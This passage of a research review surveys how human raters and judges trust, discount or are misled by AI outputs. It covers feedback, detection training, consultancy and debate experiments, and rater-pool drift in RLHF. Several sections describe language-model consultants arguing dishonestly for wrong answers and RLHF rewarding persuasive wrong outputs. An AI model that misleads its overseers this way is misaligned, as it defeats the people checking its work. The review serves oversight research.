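The AI's confidence when right overlaps with its confidence when wrong, which limits how accurate people's verdicts can be. The best rule, accepting any answer with at least 45% confidence, gives the correct verdict about 91% of the time. After round 40, people who had seen five confident errors had recovered to 90% accuracy, but they still bet 1.5 cents less than people who had seen none.

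Lower bets mainly showed that people had become less sure they could tell when the AI was right. This is slightly different from being less willing to accept its answers, since a participant could also bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. A rater who had become similarly unsure might check more answers, or just label them with less conviction.

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave participants complete feedback and no persuasive arguments, and sessions averaged less than seven minutes. They note that longer gaps between uses of a real system might weaken people's reactions to its errors. A rater who sees errors on Friday and returns on Monday could be less wary than these participants were 20 rounds after the errors.

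### Feedback on an adviser that is usually right

Feedback doesn't always reduce trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants made 12 predictions alone, then revised each one after seeing the prediction of a statistical model that was about 79% accurate. Some participants learned what each couple had decided before moving on to the next case.

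The measure of trust was the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction).

If someone first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 80% and the person settles on 60%, the weight they gave the AI's estimate is 0.5. Feedback raised the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments. Explanations of how the model worked had no reliable effect.

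Trust could still fall from one case to the next. When people had followed the AI and done worse than they would have alone, those with feedback gave its advice less weight in the next case. People without feedback did not, because they couldn't know the advice had hurt their performance. Ahn and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis that covered only the next case, so it doesn't show how long the distrust lasted.

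The loss of trust also led to more errors in the next case. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, and one bad outcome is weak evidence against a forecast. A couple with an 80% chance of wanting another date will still decide against it one time in five. Feedback on whether a quotation is genuine or a program runs would be far less noisy.

Feedback made people's reactions to the AI's advice more extreme in both directions. The share of predictions that moved away from the advice rose from 3.2% to 6.6%, while the share that went beyond it rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. People gave the advice more weight on average, which hid the increase in open disagreement. Some raters could likewise become more sceptical while average approval rose.

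### Trust over days and weeks

According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), researchers usually measure trust immediately after people use an AI, so most results apply only to single sessions. Longer studies suggest that trust can rise or fall, but they rarely record whether people accept particular wrong answers.

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of programming students said they trusted the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot more after a first class with it, and 17% said they trusted it less. After extended use, a smaller share reported a rise in trust and a larger share reported a fall (p = 0.03). This shift doesn't amount to a general loss of trust, and after extended use students were more likely to agree that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. Programmers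 can run the code and see it fail, which gives them feedback that many raters lack.

*Authorship Drift* (2026) studied 302 people as they wrote with a language model's help. Within single sessions, their trust rose steadily, by about 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale. Writing help has no answer key, so a person who likes a suggested sentence may never discover a problem with it. The same is true of much of a rater's work, such as choosing the better-written of two emails.

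Many people also report that the AI errors they know about haven't changed their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about their experiences with hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. Their trust was unchanged in 49% of cases, slightly lower in 20% and much lower in 31%. Some in the last group described a gradual decline, but others hadn't known about hallucinations and probably lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example. These are recollections, and stated trust can differ a good deal from how often people follow an AI.

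A study has to measure reliance more than once to show how it changes in a given person. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 999 people completed five daily sessions with a language model, but the researchers tested only after the fifth session whether participants would accept impossible suggestions for using a household object. This can show whether different versions of the model led to different levels of reliance by the end of the five days, but not whether a given person had become more or less reliant since the first session.

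*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested 67 people at the start of the study and again two and four weeks later. They judged news items before and after discussing them with a chatbot, then judged new items alone. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not give participants a lasting ability to detect it. Participants were learning about news, not about the chatbot's reliability, but the result suggests that helping people with one set of falsehoods may not prepare them to recognize others.

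### How quickly beliefs change and recover

A slow average decline can hide sudden changes in a few people. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each completed 30 rounds with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every round, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of rounds, their estimate didn't change.

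On average, estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. In the rounds where they changed, they moved about 95% as far as it implied. This second figure overstates how responsive people were because it leaves out every round without a change. In some of those rounds, people may also have shifted slightly without bothering to report it. Still, the decline of one point per question that Liu and colleagues found could have come from a few people losing a lot of trust while most kept theirs.

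The formula that Biswas and colleagues use as a benchmark also helps to explain why recovery is slow. Suppose someone starts out thinking the AI is right with probability p, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the belief should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

If p is 80% and S is 10, one error lowers the belief to 73%, and five in a row lower it to 53%. It then takes 20 right answers in a row to get back to 80%.

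The same formula roughly predicts what would happen in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a participant starts out believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, gives that belief the weight of ten answers, and then sees the AI get seven of the first ten rounds right. Five errors then lower the estimate to 56%, and 45 more ordinary rounds raise it only to about 65%. So even someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would end the experiment with less trust than before the errors. However, participants' bets also depended on the confidence the AI displayed.

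But the formula gives old answers as much weight as new ones, which makes sense only if the model stays the same. If developers retrain the model, a rater who keeps counting its old errors could reject good answers for weeks.

### How far distrust spreads

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust stays with the type of question that caused it. They mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on that type and 0.53 cents on the other. People had therefore noticed which type was less reliable, but their bets fell more than half as much on the type where the AI had made no confident errors.

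Distrust can spread to other systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding, the "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A rater who works on several models could carry distrust of the worst one to the others.

Distrust limited to one type of question is more selective, but it doesn't help a rater choose between two answers to the same mathematics problem, because it applies equally to both. To choose better, she needs a feature that distinguishes the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants had one such feature, the confidence percentage, and after five misleading examples they went back to using it about as well as anyone could. They also saw it as a clear number and learned the correct result after every round.

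## Studies of training and practice for people who judge model outputs

Participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' study saw a confidence percentage. Raters reading ordinary answers have to find their own warning signs, though an employer could try to teach them some. Short training and practice improve people's performance on several related tasks, usually by a small amount. But in the experiments closest to a rater's job, practised judges still accepted many wrong answers, even though they learned the correct answer after every case.

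### Learning to spot machine-written text

In an early test of training, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether a person or a language model had written a passage. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes, and each worker judged five. Untrained workers were right 58% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. Both models are long out of date.

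The researchers then gave three new groups of 390 workers brief training before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. The last group saw the same practice passages in pairs, one written by a human and one by a machine, and had to pick out the machine-written one.

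| Training | Machine texts called machine-written | Human texts called machine-written | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 52% |
| Worked examples | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 55% |
| Paired examples | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 53% |

The figures for human texts and d′ are estimates from the published averages, assuming half the passages were machine-written. Only the worked examples raised accuracy significantly, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

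The paired examples mostly made workers more suspicious of all texts. They caught as many machine texts as workers who saw worked examples, but they also suspected 45% of human texts of being machine-written, up from 35%. If the researchers had counted only the machine texts that people caught, the two kinds of training would have looked equally good.

Workers' confidence rose more than their accuracy. After the worked examples, they called about 65% of their answers definite, up from 50%, but their accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points. Agreement between workers also remained low. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no group scored above 0.11 on any kind of text.

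The worked examples did change what people paid attention to. In a sample of the untrained workers' explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. After the worked examples, the figures were 33% and 50%. Workers also relied less on mistaken ideas about what machines can't do. One untrained worker had thought that a machine wouldn't understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story. Paying more attention to content evidently isn't enough if the reader can't recognise the problems in it.

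In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) studied a game that people could play many times. Players read a passage one sentence at a time, knowing that it began with human writing, and tried to spot where a language model had taken over. They scored points for accuracy and saw the right answer after each guess. Most found the task hard and their skill varied widely, but players improved over time when given suitable incentives.

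Newer models write much better than GPT-3, yet some people can identify their work almost perfectly. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training and got no feedback during the task. They relied on words that models overuse and on broader qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

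This isn't strong evidence that exposure alone is enough to learn from. People who use ChatGPT every day know that it wrote the text in front of them, so every session gives them labelled examples of machine writing. They don't get the same labels for false claims, because they often can't tell which claims are false. The study also compared different people rather than following anyone as they gained experience, so the frequent users may have been unusually attentive readers to begin with.

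A rater who can tell that a model wrote an output may still not know whether it is right. In RLHF, a model has usually written both of the outputs that a rater compares, so recognising its style every time would not help the rater identify the right one. In the lease example, the same model could have written both the confident wrong answer and the clumsy right one.

### What training does for lie detection

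Psychologists have tried many times to teach people to detect lies, a task that resembles a rater's because both involve deciding whether to believe a statement. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people.

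Eleven of the studies reported results for lies and true statements separately. In these, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, while the 0.06 increase on true statements was indistinguishable from zero. On average, training made people better at telling lies from true statements, not just more suspicious.

The result depended on what people learned to look for. When the training taught signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying, only accuracy on true statements improved. Similarly, training raters only on misleading outputs might teach them to catch the confident lease answer but not to see the merit of the clumsy one. A rater may need both skills to choose correctly between two outputs.

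Training on what people said had larger effects than training on gestures or tone of voice. Feedback had only a small effect, though people responded strongly to it in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Those participants were learning whether to follow one adviser, whereas people learning to detect lies typically judge a series of different speakers, and knowing that one speaker lied is little help in judging the next. To learn from feedback, they have to find signs that lies have in common.

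A rater has to judge both how far to trust a model overall and which of its answers are right. Feedback on the model can help with the first, but the second is more like detecting lies, and may be even harder. A liar's effort to hide the truth can leave traces in the story, whereas a model that has learned a false claim may state it exactly as it would state a true one.

### Judges who hear one side

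In consultancy experiments, a judge hears a single consultant argue for an answer that may be wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF. Their judges chose between two answers to hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read, from the same collection as Wen and colleagues' reading task. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of the two answers, chosen at random, and could reveal short quotations that the software certified as genuine. The judge could ask questions for as long as they seemed useful.

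The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and advisers, so they knew firsthand how a dishonest consultant worked. After every session, they saw the correct answer and filled in a form on what had gone wrong or right. They also met regularly to discuss the cases that judges had got wrong. Dishonest human consultants still deceived the judges 40% of the time.

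The table compares these results with those for GPT-4 as consultant and with those from a later experiment on COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

| Study and consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human | About 88% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 |
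| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 0.7 |

The 88% figure is based on the assumption that human consultants were honest in exactly half the sessions. The last row combines figures that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. The d′ values are calculated from the percentages.

Michael and colleagues' judges developed some useful methods for detecting dishonesty. With human consultants, they learned to ask for longer quotations and for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also suggested how the other answer could be right, because a consultant who tried hard to disprove it might expose a lie. With GPT-4, asking about the other answer often exposed the model's dishonesty. Arguments with few quotations, or with quotations that didn't support the point, were another sign of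 dishonesty.

These lessons are about selective discounting, and judges accepted very few of GPT-4's wrong answers. But GPT-4 was also bad at defending those answers, so untrained judges might have rejected them too. The judges' suspicion also led them to reject about a quarter of its right answers. Michael and colleagues think judges always had some doubt about an honest consultant because they could never rule out a hidden lie.

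The study can't show how much of this skill came from experience. Michael and colleagues pooled judgments made over several months, during which the participants changed, and introduced consultancy only partway through. In about 48 of the 96 sessions with human consultants, the consultant would have been dishonest. Splitting those 48 into an early and a late half would give a difference in deception rates with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even a large improvement could go undetected.

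Judges also remained overconfident despite feedback. They gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who immediately answered 50% would score −1. With human consultants, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains only a small part of that loss. Confident mistakes lowered scores much more. Before any penalty, a judge who is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence averages about −0.83, while an equally accurate judge who always reports 95% averages about −1.18.

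### Many judgments without feedback

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment with hired annotators as judges and language models as advisers. They began with 30 judges and kept 21 after a training and test phase, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Employers also screen commercial rater pools, so these judges may resemble working raters more closely than Michael and colleagues' debaters do. The researchers gave the judges no feedback after the initial training, to limit learning.

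The judges answered the same kind of story questions. They worked through seven smaller batches over five weeks before the final experiment. In that experiment, they were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates, in which two advisers argued for opposite answers. They made 3,315 judgments in all, or about 158 each.

This is one of the longer records of people judging persuasive models, but it provides little evidence about learning. When judges read only a transcript of the debate, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across batches. The researchers changed the questions in every batch and also varied the models, prompts and length of the arguments, so harder conditions could have hidden any improvement. Judges also had little room to improve, since people who could read the whole story had scored 89% on a broader set of these questions. Accuracy in consultancy had more room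 to improve, and a repeated test with one fixed consultant would have been more informative.

Judges differed most from one another when the consultant was wrong. But in the final experiment, each judge met only about 11 wrong consultants, so chance alone would make individual acceptance rates vary by about 15 percentage points around the average. Some judges might also be much harder to mislead, and if so, it would be worth finding out what they do and teaching it to others.

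Khan and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to draw out key evidence that the consultant was hiding. In only 14% did the judge agree with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. Training judges to be less gullible would do little to prevent the first kind of mistake. Judges who made it often asked sensible questions, but a consultant who avoids the decisive passage looks much like an honest one whose story contains no such passage.

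In tests with language models as judges, the judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers generated several versions of each argument and used another model to select the most persuasive. Choosing from more versions helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended right ones. RLHF similarly favors outputs that win approval, so raters might have to become more skilled just to keep their false positive rate from rising.

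### When judges already have an opinion

The science fiction stories were unfamiliar, so judges started with no view about the answer. Rahman and colleagues instead chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, read and questioned GPT-4o's arguments over three rounds, and then answered again. The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles.

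Across 448 consultancies, judges' accuracy slipped from 61.4% before the conversation to 60.0% after it. The share of sessions in which judges held the consultant's position rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and from 39% to 63% when the consultant was wrong. Judges became more trusting, but only slightly better at telling right consultants from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.6 to 0.7).

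Sceptical judges accepted about 53% of consultants' wrong positions, compared with 71% for mainstream judges, and 82% of their right positions, compared with 86%. This looks like selective discounting, although the judges were sceptical about COVID-19, not AI. The pattern may also be peculiar to these claims, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ reliably in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same people (p = 0.11).

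Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than that baseline, and 0.231 after debate.

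The judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and the consultant was wrong in about half of them. Three or four misleading conversations are too few for a judge to learn much about a source. The main analysis also compares answers before and after each conversation, not early conversations with later ones.

### Giving the judge an opponent

In all three studies, people judged about 10 points more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy:

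| Study and advisers | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |

The exception was GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where it supplied few useful quotations and often repeated earlier ones. Khan and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected its most persuasive arguments.

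Debate doesn't require the judge to have learned anything about the advisers, because if one of them leaves out the decisive evidence, the other has a reason to produce it. In the lease example, an opponent would quote clause 22, so the rater wouldn't need to know that a later clause might restrict clause 14. The result is better evidence for changing what raters see than for training them.

Ordinary RLHF comparisons show raters two outputs side by side. Unlike arguments in a debate, the outputs don't reply to each other, and both may make the same mistake. Opposing arguments may not be enough by themselves, though. Michael and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on similar questions, with at most one round of rebuttal, found no significant benefit from debate. The judges in those experiments could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have relied less on the debaters.

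Judges still made avoidable mistakes in debate. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. An employer could teach judges to wait for a second round, or require one.

### What to tell raters about a model

Someone setting up a rating task also has to decide what to tell raters about the model. The judges in a consultancy know that their adviser is often wrong, but a rater may believe that a model is nearly always right. In *Confirmation Bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told evaluators that a model was correct most but not all of the time, and tested simple ways to help them check its answers.

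None of the methods improved accuracy overall. In the first study, showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for pages that support it, or read unclear ones in its favor. So giving raters more time to check answers won't necessarily correct their trust in the model, and may increase it.

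A briefing on a model's accuracy could change whether a rater accepts an answer. Suppose two raters notice the same suspicious feature in an answer, and that feature is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The first rater has heard that the model is right 90% of the time. Her odds that this answer is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, and she accepts it. The second has heard that the model is right 60% of the time, so his odds fall from 1.5:1 to 0.5:1, a probability of 33%, and he rejects it.

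Both raters have reasoned correctly from what they were told. But if the model is actually right 60% of the time on these questions, the first rater will approve a group of answers that are mostly wrong, and if it is right 90% of the time, the second will reject a group that are mostly right. A developer who tells raters a model's average accuracy could lead them to approve wrong answers, as the first rater did, because their questions may be much harder than average.

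Raters' beliefs about a model's abilities can also affect how they compare two outputs. In an experiment reported in 2025, changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do changed which of its behaviors they preferred. The reason is easiest to see when raters judge unfinished work. Suppose an ambitious plan for repairing a program is worth 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a modest plan is sure to earn 4. A rater who thinks the agent has an 80% chance of carrying out the ambitious plan values it at 8 points and prefers it, while a rater who puts the chance at 20% values it at 2 and prefers the modest plan.

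The two raters want the same thing but give opposite labels. Standard RLHF would treat the difference as a disagreement about values or as noise. Changing the instructions between two batches could produce the same difference, and someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the raters had learned from experience.

Telling raters less would not avoid the problem, because they would rely on their own beliefs instead. Jones and colleagues' participants started out trusting an AI adviser they knew nothing about, and Clark and colleagues' workers started out underestimating what a machine could write. An accurate general warning does not protect people very well either. Michael and colleagues' judges knew that half of the consultants were dishonest, but the dishonest ones still won 40% of the time.

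A briefing is more likely to help if it describes specific mistakes that the current model makes. It could show raters several of that model's outputs, right and wrong, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. This combines the method that worked best for Clark and colleagues with the lie-detection finding that people improve at whatever the training teaches them to recognise. The employer would have to prepare new examples when the model changed, and test raters on unseen outputs that included right ones, because a course that taught only suspicion could seem successful if every test output were wrong.

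## Records from hired rater pools: drift, turnover and quality checks

Published records of hired rater pools contain little evidence about whether raters trained to catch a model's mistakes keep catching them, because developers have mostly checked whether raters' preferences stay the same and whether raters agree with researchers or with each other. A rater could pass both checks without learning to discount misleading outputs, and some quality checks could remove raters who had learned to do so.

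### Checking a pool for drift

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 65,000 human comparisons to train OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected the comparisons in batches and warned of "labeler drift", a gradual shift in raters' criteria as new raters join and existing ones gain experience.

To check for drift, the researchers repeated one type of comparison in most batches. Raters chose between a summary by the post's own author and one from a baseline model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A change in how often raters preferred the baseline would probably have meant that their standards were changing. That rate stayed roughly constant, apart from noise.

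This check could have missed a moderate shift. If each batch contained 200 of these comparisons and raters chose the baseline in 40% of them, the difference between two batches would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a change of less than 10 points could be mistaken for noise. Opposite changes in individual raters could also cancel out.

A constant preference between two fixed sources also doesn't show how well raters judge a changing model. Suppose RLHF teaches a model to add plausible details that aren't in the post. Raters who learned to look for these details would rate the trained model's summaries lower, but might choose between the baseline and the author's summary just as before. The preference would also stay constant if raters never noticed the invented details, or if the details misled them more often as the model got better at inventing them.

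The result is weak evidence that raters had not grown suspicious of everything that sounded machine-written, because they would then have chosen the baseline less often.

A developer could get more from the same method by saving misleading outputs from each version of the model, after experts had confirmed the errors. Every batch would then mix correct outputs with saved misleading ones that the raters hadn't seen. If raters accepted fewer of the old version's errors over time, they would have improved. If they also accepted more of the new version's errors than they had of the old version's, the model would have become more misleading faster than they learned to spot its errors.

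### When feedback means agreement

Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters closely because, in an earlier project, models had learned to write summaries that raters thought were good but researchers thought were fairly poor. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

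After raters started work, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, which let the researchers show raters where they disagreed with others. Raters could also ask questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes in video calls. The researchers kept good raters throughout the project and fired the lowest performers.

This is much more feedback than Wen and colleagues' evaluators got, but the "right answer" was another person's preference. That's a reasonable standard for summaries of short posts, because a researcher can check every claim against the post. On one set of comparisons, though, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, while raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but discussion can spread one person's mistake as well as bring out evidence that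 someone missed.

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT contractors also relied on agreement. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitive topics they could recognise. None of these criteria directly measured whether a candidate could catch a confidently worded false answer.

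If researchers fall for the same outputs as raters, a cutoff based on agreement with the researchers can remove the raters who aren't misled and keep those who are. Suppose one comparison in five pairs a persuasive wrong answer with a plain right one, and the researchers prefer the wrong answer in 70% of these pairs. On all other comparisons, every rater agrees with them 80% of the time. A rater who falls for every persuasive wrong answer will agree with the researchers on 78% of all comparisons and pass a 75% cutoff, while a rater who never falls for one will agree on 70% and fail. If the researchers kept the second rater and gave her feedback based on their own choices, she would learn to trust the persuasive answers.

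Asking more raters doesn't solve this problem. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater, because voting cancels individual mistakes. But if each rater independently accepts a misleading output 60% of the time, a majority of three will accept it 65% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also found that excluding raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

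*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also gave raters "systematic, actionable feedback" based on assessments of the quality of its preference data. Such feedback can help raters discount misleading outputs only if the reviewers find errors that the raters missed.

### New raters, new models and new instructions

The weekly batch sizes in *Llama 2* suggest how quickly a rater pool can change. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356, about 45 times as many. Annotators worked faster with practice, but even if each had doubled their weekly output, the workforce would have had to grow about 22-fold. First-week annotators would then have made up at most about 5% of the workforce by the fourteenth week, even if none had left. Nearly half of all the comparisons came from the final three weeks.

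The raters' material also changed. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model and collected new comparisons on the latest ones. It also asked annotators to write simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. Meta attributed the growing share of pairs that raters called nearly equal to better models, but harder prompts could also have contributed. Raters who had come to distrust both answers might also see less difference between them. To separate these explanations, Meta could have given experienced raters some pairs from the early batches later on.

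A change in rater instructions can look like learning. When OpenAI collected training labels for InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. Someone comparing the two sets of labels might think that raters had learned to reject false answers, when they had only followed new instructions.

Turnover may matter less if new raters judge much as the old ones did. The InstructGPT paper split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group, so the choices of unfamiliar raters were nearly as predictable. But new raters may also share the old ones' weaknesses. If one group approves of confident quotation, a reward model trained on its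 choices could correctly predict that the next group will too.

### Fatigue, severity and stress

Raters also change for reasons unrelated to the source they are judging. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines photograph-labelling data in which the accuracy of 18 of 2,571 annotators fell by more than 10 points. Other annotators remained accurate on the same images, so the images did not cause the decline. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which shows that a rater can pass such checks and still become much less reliable within a session. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images before deteriorating sharply, and another briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and then recovered.

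The same paper cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of normal images early in the morning but 71.7% late in the morning. If RLHF raters changed in the same way, they would reject more correct outputs as the day went on, and a developer might mistake their fatigue for learned suspicion.

Exam boards have to watch for a similar change in markers, who may become harsher or more lenient over a marking season. If a marker starts taking two marks off every script, the board can add them back. In RLHF, this uniform harshness cancels out when a rater compares two outputs. But the board can't fix the scores by adding marks if the marker has begun to reward fluent essays over accurate ones.

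Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no evidence that such shifts occur. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, not from ranking ordinary outputs, though the same workers may do both.

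They argue that if a rater's preferences depend on her state, the reward model fits an average of her choices across the states in the data. Independent ups and downs around a stable preference tend to average out, but a persistent shift does not. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal a shift they all share.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that researchers usually have no record of what each rater has already seen, and may not have reliable rater IDs. Testing whether a rater's false positive rate falls with exposure requires both, however many labels a developer releases.

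### Forgotten choices and changed minds

To learn from a mistake, a rater has to connect it with the judgment that led to it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of their own preferences. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why.

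Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Wu's result suggests a problem with delayed feedback. If a rater hears on Friday that she approved a wrong answer on Monday, she may explain the choice with reasons she never had, and learn the wrong lesson. An employer could reduce this risk by showing her both outputs and her original choice again. The result doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong or arbitrary, because Wu made the swaps after participants had chosen. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, since 40% showed some sign of awareness across the justifications and a later questionnaire.

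The experiment gives only weak evidence about whether people became more watchful. If each swap had an independent 9% chance of detection, about 34 of the 50 participants would have missed all four. In fact, 39 did. People who caught one swap may have looked harder for others, or a few may have been more attentive from the start, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

In another experiment, Wu swapped preference labels at random before training reward models on them. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. A developer who tracked this accuracy could miss an improvement in raters as easily as a decline. For example, if 5% of comparisons include a misleading answer and raters learn to change their choice on half of those, only 2.5% of the labels change.

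Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many human feedback labels don't reflect genuine preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Some close votes would flip no matter which annotators the researchers removed. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it wasn't just random noise. The flips don't show that anyone had learned to distrust a model. They also don't show which majority was right, because judgments of harm often have no agreed answer.

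But a filter like this could hide learning. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether annotators give the same response to the same item at different times, and treating low consistency as a possible sign that they have no real preference. Suppose a rater approves the lease answer in January, learns to look for exceptions, and rejects it in March. She would look less reliable on this test than a rater who approved it both times. To avoid removing raters who have improved, a developer would have to include items with known answers and check whether the changes were mostly from wrong to right.

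### When a model suggests the label

Raters can also move towards a model's judgment. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccine decisions in New York. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted in the interface.

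People who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. They also reported more confidence, although they worked no faster. The language models then appeared more accurate when measured against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

These tasks had several plausible answers, so adopting a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Most people labelled only about 20 excerpts and got no feedback on whether the suggestions were good. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether people would learn to discount poor suggestions. It does show how a pool can come to agree with a model more without the model improving. A developer who measured raters by that agreement would mistake dependence on the model for skill.

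This problem matters more as developers mix human and machine judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models to label some of its preference data. The models followed the human annotators' guideline without its passages on using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, on web search. So the human annotators had guidance on using language models in their own work. An annotator who asks a model for help may approve an error because the assisting model makes the same error as the model being rated.

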